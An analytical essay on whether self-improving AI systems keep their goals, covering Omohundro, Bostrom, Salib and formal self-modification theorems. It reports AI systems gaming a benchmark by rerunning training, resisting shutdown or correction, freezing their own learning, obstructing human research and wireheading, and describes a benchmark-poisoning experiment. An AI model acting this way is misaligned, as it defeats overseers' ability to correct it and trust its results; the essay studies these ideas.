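# Motivational stability and path-dependence in self-improving machines

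## The question and the terms it needs

A self-improving machine is a system that changes itself, or builds a successor, to perform better, including at making the next change. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that beats people at every intellectual task could design a better machine than itself, which could then design a better one still. Much of the later debate is about how fast this process would go. A separate problem is what would keep the machines improving, and what goal the improvement would serve.

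Edward Boyden, a neuroscientist at MIT, raised that problem in a short essay for MIT Technology Review, *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (2009). The "singularity" is a period of technological change so rapid that nobody can predict what follows. Boyden wrote that most accounts of it consider only the growth of intelligence, not what might happen to motivation along the way.

Boyden argued that intelligence alone changes little. People who get things done also pursue a goal doggedly, sometimes against the evidence. He found Marvin, the superintelligent robot in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* who mostly sits and complains, as plausible as the driven machines of *Terminator II*. A very advanced intelligence might work out that the sun will burn out in a few billion years, conclude that building a smarter machine is pointless, and play video games instead. Builders would therefore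 need what he called "motivation amplification". Each machine must want both to do its work and to build a lasting motivation into the next one.

Boyden added other ways for the loop to fail. A more intelligent being can envision more possibilities, and some of them may distract it from the original goal. When an action has very many adjustable features, comparing the options may take more effort than the machine can spare, and it can still carry out only a few of them. Substitutes can also take over a motivation, as drugs do in addiction and e-mail does more mildly. If successive machines invent ever more absorbing technologies and have ever less effect on the world, the series might end in the opposite of a singularity. Boyden called that ending a fixed point, the mathematical term for a state that stays the same when a process is repeated. His example was a society of people who watch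 internet videos forever.

The essay is conjecture, and parts of it are weak. The dying sun makes a project pointless only for a mind that already cares about permanence, and the same reasoning would count equally against video games. The comparisons with human boredom and addiction depend on how human brains work, and a machine need not work the same way. The points about substitutes and fixed points are stronger because they don't depend on human psychology. Any system guided by a signal of success may find an easier way to get the signal, and any process that takes its own output as input may reach a state where it stops changing.

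This raises three questions about self-improving machines. Do a machine's goals survive its own redesign? Can its motivation last when nobody supplies a reward? Can early choices trap self-improvement in a state that reinforces itself? The answers are partly independent. A machine might keep its goals but stop pursuing them, or it might work constantly on goals its first builders would not recognise.

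### Goals, rewards and resting states

An agent's *goal* is what it tries to bring about. For a program that repairs software, the goal might be software that works. A *utility function* makes the goal exact by assigning each outcome or history a number that measures how good it is by the agent's goals. The program's utility function might assign 10 to a working release, 0 to a broken one, and minus 1,000 to one that wipes the customer's data. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks its next action based on what has happened so far. Part of the program's policy might be "If the patch is untested, test it."

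Two programs may behave alike on every job so far and yet have different goals. The difference would show only on a job that neither has been given. This makes language models hard to study, since nobody writes a utility function into them. Researchers observe parts of a model's policy and infer its goals from them, if "goals" is the right word at all.

*Reward* is the score a learner learns from. An *external reward* comes from outside the learner, such as a human rating or a test result. An *intrinsic reward* is a score the learner computes from its own states, such as its surprise or its confidence. Both are distinct from a goal. Training on test results may produce a program that aims to write working software, or one that aims to pass tests, and the two will look identical until the tests allow faulty software to pass. *Wireheading* means securing the signal of success without the success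 itself, and it is the general form of Boyden's worry about substitutes.

A *successor* is the next version of a system, either a rewritten copy of it or a new model it helped to train. A system's *final goals* are those it pursues for their own sake, and *goal preservation* means keeping them the same through a self-modification or in a successor. *Value drift* is gradual change in a system's goals or dispositions over successive updates.

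A *fixed point* is a state that the redesign step maps to itself, so further steps change nothing. Zero, for example, is a fixed point of halving. The *basin of attraction* of a fixed point is the set of starting states from which the process ends there. The term "fixed point" is neutral, although Boyden used it for a dead end. A machine that improves its abilities at every step while its goals stay the same has reached a fixed point in its goals, which is what a designer who cares about goal preservation wants. Whether a fixed point is desirable depends on which features of the machine have stopped changing and whether anyone would have chosen the values at which they stopped.

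*Path-dependence* means that where a process ends depends on its early steps and their order. *Lock-in* is stronger and means that the process itself makes a state hard or impossible to leave. A repair program that happens to start in one programming language may end up specialised in it, which is path-dependence. It becomes locked in if it also deletes every test written in other languages, because no later version can then detect what it lacks.

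### Three ways for a system to change

An AI agent today consists of a language model and ordinary software around it: prompts, memory, tools, and the program that calls the model. The agent can rewrite that software. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that does this. Their algorithm picks an agent from an archive of earlier ones, and that agent adds a feature to its own codebase, producing a new agent. The language model stays frozen, and the agent cannot edit the procedure that runs the archive. *Hyperagents* (2026) extended the design so that the agent can also rewrite the part that proposes and applies the changes. A survey, *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), describes related systems, including Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

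Retraining changes a model more deeply, because it adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Developers retrain models routinely, and AI agents have begun to design some of the retraining. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the job of retraining a different model, rather than themselves, to reduce faults such as deception. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained that model for about half an hour on one chip, and tried again to raise its safety benchmark scores. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

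The third way is to train a new model from scratch. No AI system yet does this on its own, but AI does contribute. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI has said that its latest models had meaningful design input from AI, although the company credits its faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power.

Rewriting an agent's code, retraining it and building a new model pose different problems for goal preservation. An agent that rewrites its code keeps the dispositions that training put into its weights, though a new prompt may direct them toward different ends. Retraining acts directly on those dispositions. A new model acquires its dispositions from its training data and objective. It doesn't automatically inherit those of an older model, though the older model may have written some of the data.

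Changes also differ in how much they affect later changes. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent can add an instruction to run tests, which changes its policy. It can instead change the rule that selects its training examples so that more of them show missed tests, which alters how it learns every later policy. Or it can change how it revises such rules, for instance by replacing a simple adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidate rules. Pu and colleagues reserve the term *recursive self-improvement* for systems that make this last kind of change and then reuse the result.

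In a small experiment, Roesner and Kohno planted tasks in the benchmark of a Hyperagents system. The tasks rewarded skipping a security check on web connections, and the part of the system that makes improvements responded by adding a standing instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, and they kept doing so after further rounds on a clean benchmark. An early change persisted, so this is path-dependence in a running system, but it falls short of lock-in because a person could have deleted the instruction.

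### How far AI now does AI research

Whether this is urgent depends on how much of the self-improvement loop already runs without people. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. When told to speed up a program that trains a small model, Claude Mythos Preview achieved a speed-up of about 52 times, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach four times. Claude remained much weaker at choosing goals. In a project where Claude agents designed every experiment, people still picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research organisation, but that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. OpenAI wrote in a November update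 that by October agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, up from 23% in March.

Company figures like these measure activity better than judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested judgement more directly. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. There were eight research tasks, with a budget of 40 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. The study measured efficiency by the computing time needed to match the best human expert on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final result, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months. Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to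 the literature in the 540 model submissions that they classified, or in any of the human submissions.

One variation in TasteVal is relevant to motivation without a supplied reward. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score, so the models had to construct their own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of experts who had worked with the score. The drop is not statistically significant with only four tasks, and the experts were never tested without the score. The benchmark also does not test the choice of a problem, which Jaffe and Sherburn count as part of research taste.

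AI models have done worse at inventing new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which two models each had 3,000 hours of chip time to devise a new training method. Their results were compared with a recent human method that neither had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after a correction for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better number by chance, and their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the result. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating or confusion. Either way, it is a modest example of models raising a measured result without improving what it measures, in work that a self-improving machine would have to do well.

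In all of these cases people supplied the goal, and usually the score as well. The present loop therefore provides little evidence so far about whether a machine would keep improving itself for reasons of its own.

### Kinds of evidence

Nobody has watched a machine redesign itself unaided over many generations, so the evidence on all three questions is indirect. Philosophical argument can establish what follows from an assumption about rational agents, and it can expose hidden assumptions, like the regard for permanence in Boyden's example. It cannot establish whether a given machine satisfies the assumption. Theorems give certainty about idealised agents, but they apply to a trained network only so far as the network has the properties that the proof uses.

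Mathematical models of repeated change can show that lock-in is possible under stated rules, and how large an early difference has to be before it matters. Estimating how often lock-in happens requires measured rates, some of which come from controlled training experiments. In these experiments, researchers can identify a cause by changing one thing, such as the source of the reward, and holding the rest constant, though they usually use smaller models and far fewer updates than the question concerns. Observing models left running for long stretches can reveal behaviour that no one thought to test for, but it seldom shows whether the cause was the model, its instructions or the setting.

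## Philosophical arguments: would a rational machine keep its goals?

The best-known argument that a machine would keep its goals while redesigning itself comes from computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their goals from change unless something counteracts the tendency. He explained the reasoning more informally in a talk and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

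### Omohundro's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. An agent picks the actions that it expects to serve its goals best.
2. Changing its own software is one of those actions, so the agent judges a proposed change as it would judge any other action.
3. At the moment of choice, the agent has only its present goals to judge by.
4. What the agent does later will depend on the goals it has later.

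A rational agent would refuse to change its goals because a future self with different goals would do less to achieve its present ones. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning books, its future self would work to destroy the books it now values.

Suppose a machine whose only goal is to maximize the total number of paperclips makes a million a year and expects to run for ten years. An engineer offers it two upgrades. Both double its speed, but one also replaces its goal with making thumbtacks.

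| Choice | Paperclips in ten years | Thumbtacks in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 million | 0 |
| Faster, same goal | 20 million | 0 |
| Faster, new goal | 0 | 20 million |

The machine chooses among the three options by counting paperclips, and by that count the thumbtack upgrade is the worst. It would consider the upgrade a great success afterwards, but it makes the decision beforehand, while its goal is still paperclips. It therefore has reason to refuse even if it doesn't fear change and isn't attached to its own character.

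Real upgrades carry risks that nobody can know for certain in advance. Suppose the only upgrade on offer doubles the machine's speed but has a 30% chance of switching its goal to thumbtacks. The expected total is then 14 million paperclips, more than the 10 million it would make without the upgrade, so the machine accepts. In general, if an upgrade multiplies output by *k*, a machine that maximizes the expected total should accept whenever the chance of losing its goal is below 1 − 1/*k*. For a tenfold speed-up, that limit is 90%.

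Omohundro's argument therefore gives the machine a reason to avoid changing its goal, but a large enough gain can outweigh it. The risks also compound. Suppose the machine takes ten upgrades in a row, each doubling its speed with a 10% risk of losing its goal. Each upgrade is rational by the machine's own standard because it raises expected paperclip production, and together they raise the expected rate about 357 times. However, the chance that the machine still has the goal of making paperclips falls to 35%.

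Omohundro also expected self-improving machines to make their goals more explicit. Builders may leave a goal implicit in a complicated algorithm, but a machine that expects many redesigns has a reason to state the goal clearly so that later versions serve it too. It also has a reason to remove inconsistencies. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep paying to travel in circles without ending up better off. Rivals exploit only the inconsistencies they have found, but a machine that inspects its own design can look for all of them. Omohundro concluded that such machines would end up with an explicit utility function and would guard it.

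The traveller can fix the circle by reversing any one of the three preferences, and each repair puts a different city at the top. Consistency alone doesn't favour one repair over another. A machine that starts with muddled goals, as a trained network may, could therefore change them while clarifying them, and the result could depend on which inconsistency it noticed first. Omohundro's argument is much weaker for such a machine than for one whose goals are already definite.

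### Bostrom's version and his exceptions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, "goal-content integrity". In *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), he reasoned that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a present reason to prevent changes to them. He limited the claim to final goals, so a paperclip machine should readily drop the subgoal of buying steel wire if it finds something cheaper.

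Bostrom also disliked Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns for good reasons without having any drive to do so, and a machine could protect its goals in the same way. For software, he thought, keeping its goals could matter more than survival, because a program that can copy itself loses little when someone deletes one copy, provided another copy carries on with the same aims.

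A machine could also examine its goals without changing them. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) imagines a paperclip maximiser that considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. The machine can judge "better" only by the number of paperclips, so it asks which goal would lead to more of them and keeps its own. People's values seem to change more easily. Bostrom suggested that people often let their final goals drift because they don't know exactly what those goals are. A language model could let its goals drift for the same reason, since nobody has written them down.

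Bostrom listed four situations in which an agent might deliberately change a final goal:

- Others can see the agent's goals and will treat it better if it has different ones. An agent might make promise-keeping a final goal so that partners will trust it with a deal.
- Others simply care what its goals are, and the agent has a reason to please or frustrate them.
- The agent has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that compassion motivates.
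- Part of its utility function costs more to store or process than that part is ever likely to be worth.

Omohundro had already allowed for versions of three of these cases. In his deliberately odd example of a goal about goals, a machine's utility function measures how long its stored utility function equals zero, so the machine does best by overwriting the stored function with zero. He thought this case and the storage case were unlikely in practice, and found the third more interesting. An agent in a conflict might add a taste for revenge, even at its own expense, to its utility function and show this to its opponents to give them a reason not to attack.

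The 2021 paper adds a harsher social case, in which a stronger AI kidnaps the paperclip maximiser, reads its source code, and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. Because the captor can check, pretending to obey would not work. If obeying would lead to more paperclips than defiance, the maximiser's own goal gives it a reason to abandon that goal.

### Changing goals to win trust

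A machine that has to deal with other agents will meet the social exceptions constantly. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, worked them into a general case. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a machine with broad abilities at or above the human level. The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.)

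Their central example is a game with two moves. Alice can be nice or mean to a machine, which promises to reward her if she is nice. Suppose that her help would give the machine 10 million paperclips and the reward would use up 3 million. Once Alice has helped, rewarding her would only leave the machine with fewer paperclips, so a machine that cares only about paperclips will break its promise. Alice foresees this and doesn't help, so the machine gains nothing.

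Now suppose the machine first adds a penalty for breaking its word, equivalent to 5 million paperclips, to its utility function and lets Alice inspect the result. Keeping the promise now scores 7 million and cheating scores 5 million. Alice can see that the machine will keep its promise, so she helps. The machine ends up with 7 million paperclips instead of none, so the change served its original goal.

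A reputation for honesty might earn partners' trust without any change of goal. Miller and colleagues doubted that it always would, because a single betrayal can be worth more than all the later deals. A bad reputation also does less harm to a machine that can rewrite its goals, because it can win back trust after cheating by visibly rewriting itself again. Partners who know this will put less weight on its record.

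Miller and colleagues named three conditions that are likely to hold in most cases where a machine deliberately changes its goals: it expects the change to serve its old utility function better, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. How far its goals change depends on the number and power of the other agents. If the machine is by far the most powerful agent, it can keep its goals as they are. If there are a few other strong agents, it will probably make some concessions. If it is one of many equals competing to survive, it might trade away almost all of its original goals, and the survivors might converge on nearly the same utility function.

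The machine judges each of these bargains by its current goals, which may differ from its original ones. If each bargain removed a tenth of the weight remaining on paperclips, 20 bargains would leave about 12% of the original weight. The order of the bargains could also matter. In the story that opens the paper, the machine first gives half of its concern to its programmers so that they won't turn it off, and later divides its concern equally among paperclips, the programmers and humanity. A machine that had met a different group first would have entered the next negotiation with different values. Omohundro's premises therefore allow gradual, path-dependent value drift in which the agent approves of every step.

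The condition about observation limits how widely this applies today. Nobody can reliably read a language model's goals from its weights, so such a model could not easily prove to Alice that its goals had changed. Miller and colleagues also accept that their paperclip machine would have done best to keep its goal and fool people into thinking it friendly. Their argument works best for machines whose goals others can inspect, or that expect to be caught if they lie.

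Omohundro illustrated wireheading with a chess robot that has an internal register counting its wins. If its utility function rewards a high number in the register, the robot can raise the number directly without playing chess. If the function rewards games actually won, faking the count achieves nothing. Miller and colleagues concluded that a wireheading machine hasn't changed its goal, and that its builders were wrong about what the goal was. Goal preservation is therefore no defence against wireheading, and a machine that protects a badly specified goal will also preserve the flaw in it.

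### The timing problem

The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom want a conclusion that holds for machines with almost any final goal, however strange, so their argument can rely only on means-rationality. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent that drops its goal does not violate means-rationality.

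An example close to one by Southan and colleagues shows what they call the timing problem. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. On Monday she paints half of it. That evening she can press a button to preserve her goal overnight, but she leaves it alone, knowing that the goal will then disappear. On Tuesday she no longer wants a blue wall and does something else. Because she worked towards the goal on Monday and no longer had it on Tuesday, at no time did she have the goal and fail at it.

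An obvious reply is that Marian made her mistake on Monday evening. She still wanted a blue wall then, and she knew it would stay half white unless she pressed the button. Pressing it was a means to her end, just as buying paint was. Throwing away the paint on Monday evening would have been irrational at once, even though she would not have missed it until Tuesday.

Southan and colleagues agree about the paint but think that goals are a special case. Without paint, Marian would wake up on Tuesday with a goal she could not achieve, whereas losing the goal leaves her with nothing to fail at. A critic can answer that means-irrationality is failing to take the necessary means, whether or not anyone is disappointed afterwards, and so Marian was irrational not to press the button.

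The dispute is about what having a goal involves. The critic assumes that Marian, on Monday, cares about the colour of the wall on Wednesday whatever she may want by then. Southan and colleagues reply that this assumption goes beyond instrumental rationality, because an agent can intend to bring something about without caring what happens once the intention has gone. They argue only that an agent breaks no rule of means-rationality by letting its goal go. They don't predict that machines will abandon their goals, and they accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent better at achieving it.

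Whether a machine accepts the thumbtack upgrade depends on the extra assumption. A machine that scores all ten years by its present goal gives the upgrade a score of zero and refuses it. A machine that scores each year by the goal it will have in that year would compare 20 million wanted thumbtacks with 10 million wanted paperclips and accept. It would have an even stronger preference for a goal so easy that it could hardly fail. A third machine that considered only the paperclips it could make before the upgrade took effect would have no preference. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument, with a condition of this kind, in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*.

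Omohundro's argument succeeds for a machine that scores its whole future by its present goals, despite the timing problem. Such a machine ranks the thumbtack upgrade last and turns it down, whether or not philosophers would call accepting it irrational. But Omohundro claimed much more in his talk, where he said that systems face the same pressures whether they use neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. Southan and colleagues are right that rationality alone does not support so general a claim, which also needs a premise about how the agent values times when its goals will be different.

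There is some reason to expect that premise to hold for useful machines. Developers will favour agents that persist, because an agent that might lose interest overnight is not much use for a job that takes a week. But Omohundro's argument needs a stronger property than persistence at a task. A coding agent might work on a repair for days and still be indifferent to a retraining run that would give it other projects.

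### Would the machine decline to improve itself?

Omohundro expected machines to improve themselves and also to guard their goals. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), law professor Peter Salib argued that these aims conflict, because a machine that builds a more capable successor without being able to set the successor's goals faces the same danger people face when they build advanced AI. He concluded that many machines able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to.

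The machine might try to protect itself by training its successor on the same objective function, the rule that scores a learner during training. Salib saw two problems with this. First, the rule usually scores a learner only on its own output, so a successor trained to maximise the paperclips that *it* makes would treat its creator as a rival for steel. Second, even if the machine avoided this by giving both systems one shared score, training might fail to make that score the successor's goal. Suppose that a machine was rewarded for bending metal into paperclips and came to value bending metal. Its successor, trained on the same rule, discovers that casting paperclips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor would then score higher on the objective function but serve the first machine's actual goal very badly.

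Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a learner picks up a goal that went along with reward in training but differs from the goal its trainers intended. Salib described an experiment in which an AI earned rewards for opening chests with keys. In training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Researchers then moved the AI to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, and it kept collecting keys it could not use.

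Salib thought that such errors could be path-dependent. Early rewards reinforce whichever substitute goal the learner happens to hit on, and it may be easier for each later update to build on that goal than to start again. If he is right, two successors trained with the same rule could end up with different goals because of accidents early in training. To prevent this, the first machine would have to find its own goal among billions of weights and transfer it. Salib noted that people also lacked the tools to do this.

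Salib argued that whether a machine would act on the danger depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognising the risk, improving itself, and aligning a successor with its own goals. He considered recognising the risk the easiest, since ordinary filmgoers can follow the plot of *Terminator 2*, whereas few people can advance the state of the art in AI and nobody has solved alignment. A machine would therefore most likely understand the danger before it could improve itself, and be able to improve itself before it could do so safely. Salib predicted that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the decision were up to the AIs.

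AI systems now do a large share of the research at leading companies, and no such plateau has appeared. This is only weak evidence against Salib, because the systems are following instructions and he predicted what they would choose. It does expose a gap in his reasoning, however. Salib observed that GPT-4, the leading model when he wrote, could easily explain why an AI might fear a more capable AI. But a model that can write a good essay on the risk of misaligned successors may still help to train one when a user asks, because explaining a danger is different from having goals that the danger threatens and acting to protect them.

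A more direct reply to Salib is that many improvements, such as running on faster chips, using more memory, or building a better search tool, hardly affect a machine's goals. Salib accepted that faster hardware was fairly safe, but he answered that a machine might need something as conspicuous as a semiconductor factory to get it, and that a mind running much faster might develop new priorities. The need for a factory matters less when AI companies are already buying all the chips they can for their models.

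Rewriting only the code around a frozen language model is also fairly safe, but not completely. In Roesner and Kohno's experiment, the instruction to skip security checks spread without any retraining.

A machine could also make exact copies of itself without changing its weights. Salib worried that the machine's goal may refer to the machine itself. If its goal is to maximise the metal that *it* bends, each copy's goal will be to maximise the metal that the copy itself bends, so the copies would compete with one another. He expected such goals to be common, because training rewards a learner for what the learner does. The machine could limit the danger by giving each copy one short task and then deleting the copy, though that would also limit what the copies could achieve.

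Reluctance to self-improve might also mainly slow the machines that people have least reason to fear. A machine that only aims to make paperclips has a short goal to pass on and an easy test of success, while a machine with something like the full range of human values has far more to get wrong and would hesitate longer. The strength of this objection depends on how the machine stores its goal. A programmer can easily copy one line of code that counts paperclips. In a trained network, the same goal may be spread through the weights as untidily as any other, and its simplicity would make it easier to copy only if the machine could find it.

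Competition is a harder problem for Salib's argument. If nine machines decline to improve themselves and a tenth goes ahead regardless of its successor's goals, the tenth machine's successors will soon be the most capable. Developers add to this pressure, since a company has little use for a research model that won't help build the next one, and can retrain or replace it.

The threat of replacement can change the paperclip machine's decision. Suppose the machine makes 1 million paperclips a year, and an upgrade would double its speed for the rest of a ten-year period but carry a 40% risk of changing its goal. A year's research would cut that risk to 5%. Upgrading now yields an expected 12 million paperclips. Waiting yields 1 million in the first year and an expected 17.1 million after that, so the machine should wait, much as Salib predicted. But if its owners will scrap it at the end of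 the year unless it has improved, waiting yields only 1 million, and the machine should upgrade now. Salib pointed out that people tend to stop running obsolete models. He treated this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human research, but it is equally a reason for an AI to upgrade before it is replaced.

Salib responded to the problem of competition by arguing that machines may cooperate better than people do. They could show one another their code, or predict an opponent that is an exact copy of themselves, and at first there might be very few of them. They might even sabotage human laboratories to stop more capable systems from appearing. But sharing code reveals a machine's intentions only if the reader can find goals in it, and successors were dangerous because that is difficult. Salib acknowledged in a note that this could be a hard problem. Exact copies avoid it, but rival companies'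 models are not exact copies of one another.

### What argument alone can establish

Philosophical argument can show that a machine which scores its whole future by its present goals has a reason to keep them, but not how strong that reason is. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* makes a related objection to Bostrom. It argues that arguments of this kind need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support his more alarming conclusions. On the simplest account, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. By that standard, a machine built to make paperclips has a reason to guard against even a one-in-a-million chance of losing its goal. But if 10 million paperclips are at stake, removing that risk is worth only ten paperclips, so the machine should not adopt a safeguard that would mean making eleven fewer.

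The decision therefore depends on quantities that an analysis of rationality cannot supply, such as how far a trained system looks beyond its next redesign, if it does so at all, and how often a given kind of retraining changes what a system pursues. For example, if an upgrade would double a machine's output, a 40% chance of losing the goal is worth taking, but a 60% chance is not.

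## Theorems about agents that can rewrite themselves

Proving anything about self-modification requires specifying exactly what an agent can change and when. Everitt and colleagues give every action two parts. One part does something in the world, such as moving a chess piece, and the other picks the policy that will choose the agent's next action. The agent rewrites itself when it picks a policy different from its current one. In a variant of the model, the agent picks its next utility function instead, and then acts to serve that function as well as possible.

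After each action the agent receives an observation, and it has beliefs about how likely each observation is. Its utility function scores every step from 0 to 1. The agent discounts later scores by multiplying each one by a discount factor, γ (gamma), once for every step it has to wait. If γ is 0.9, a score of 1 is worth 0.9 one step ahead and 0.81 two steps ahead. A score of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

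In Everitt and colleagues' model, the agent can make any change to itself at any step, without penalty. They deliberately gave it more control than any real machine has, reasoning that if an agent with this much freedom makes no harmful changes, an agent with less freedom won't either. They also defined self-modification narrowly, so that an agent rewrites itself only if it replaces its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. A policy takes the whole history as its input, so a learner that plays better after a thousand games may have followed one policy throughout.

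### Three ways to value the future

An agent compares its options by predicting what will follow from each and scoring the result. If the agent can rewrite itself, its utility function and its policy may both be different later. Everitt and colleagues therefore defined three agents by which utility function scores the future and whose policy the agent expects to act in it:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have by then.
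- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function, and predicts it as if its present policy would always be in charge.
- A *realistic* agent also scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts that any policy it installs will really take over.

An agent at step *t* adds up γ^(k−t) × *u* over every step *k* from *t* onwards. For *u*, the hedonistic agent uses u_(k+1), the utility function it will have just after step *k*. The ignorant and realistic agents use u_t, their current utility function, at every step.

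Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent playing chess through a text interface. At each step it receives a reward between 0 and 1, depending on whether its move was legal and who has won, and its utility function equals the latest reward. A bug in the interface lets it send a command that sets its utility function to a constant 1. Suppose that γ is 0.9, that good play earns 0.5 per step on average, that an agent that no longer cares about the game earns nothing, and that the agent can send the command along with a normal move. The three agents then value the command very differently.

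| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to act | Value of playing on | Value of sending the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Future | Present or future (the result is the same) | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | Present | Future | 5 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent sends the command, the ignorant agent is indifferent, and the realistic agent refuses. The realistic agent's 0.5 comes from the one good move it would make while sending the command. The paperclip machine that accepts thumbtacks because it will want them later is hedonistic in this sense.

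### What the three theorems prove

A hedonistic agent does best by setting its utility function to a constant 1, in any situation and whatever its original goal (Theorem 14). No step can score more than 1, so no plan can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and the constant function reaches that maximum. After the change, the agent's actions no longer affect its score. It may not care whether anyone switches it off, or it may care only about surviving so that nobody can change the function back. Everitt and colleagues did not work out when each outcome would occur, but they worried most about agents focused on survival, which could be hard to stop.

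The ignorant agent is indifferent to changing itself (Theorem 15). If two plans differ only in which policy the agent installs at one step, it predicts the same actions, observations and scores for both, because it expects to keep following its present policy. It therefore rates the plans equally, even if one installs a policy that ruins the agent. Everitt and colleagues also count physical accidents as self-modification, such as a Mars rover damaging its computer by running into a rock. An ignorant rover would plan its route as though it would drive just as well after the damage.

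Some standard learning algorithms make a similar mistake. In the "whisky and gold" test from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), an agent crossing a grid to reach gold can drink whisky on the way for a small reward, but its exploration rate then rises to 0.9, so most of its moves become random. Off-policy algorithms learn the best policy by assuming the agent can follow it. After the whisky, the best policy is still to walk straight to the gold, so these algorithms underrate the harm of drinking. On-policy algorithms are more robust because they learn from what the agent actually does, including its random moves.

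An earlier theorem about goal preservation, in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), shows that an agent will never replace its policy if it does so only for a strict improvement. An optimal agent has already chosen the best plan available, so no replacement can be strictly better. Hibbard thought the condition reasonable because an agent has no reason to rewrite itself for no gain. But the result depends heavily on that condition. Everitt and colleagues pointed out that it holds even for ignorant agents, because an agent that never switches to a policy it rates as merely equal will not stumble into a bad one.

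Theorem 16 drops Hibbard's condition and allows the agent to break ties in any way. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs will choose actions just as good as the original policy would have chosen, judged by the original utility function. The proof assumes that the current policy is optimal and considers a successor that would act badly after some observation. The model gives every observation a probability above zero, so installing this successor has a strictly lower expected score than keeping the original policy. An optimal policy never takes the lower-scoring option, so it does not install the flawed successor. The next policy is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to each one after that.

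The theorem allows harmless rewrites, such as faster code that plays the same moves, and even a successor that would behave badly in situations that never arise. It also does not stop the chess agent from wireheading, for instance by making the chess program report false wins, because that leaves the utility function unchanged.

Everitt and colleagues admit that the realistic agent's success is nearly a tautology, because they measured performance by the original utility function, which is exactly what that agent maximises. Comparing the agents is more informative, because all three optimise perfectly but only the realistic one reliably protects its goal. Omohundro's argument therefore needs the extra premise about how the agent values its future.

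### The agent that freezes its own learning

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a mistake in its utility function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes one such agent, which starts with a reward function favouring rocks. It keeps gathering rocks and avoids the user so that nobody can change the function.

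The agent may also try to stop itself from learning. Suppose a household robot has a rough utility function that rewards tidy rooms, and its designers plan to revise the function as they find out what the family wants. One revision would make the robot leave a half-built model railway on the floor. That future is worse according to the robot's present utility function, so the robot does best to disable the revisions. Everitt and colleagues concluded more generally that if learning changes a realistic agent's utility function, the agent will prefer to become one that no longer learns. The designers could avoid the problem with a fixed function that rewards whatever the family turns out to want. New evidence about the family would then help the robot score well, but such a function is much harder to write than one that rewards tidiness.

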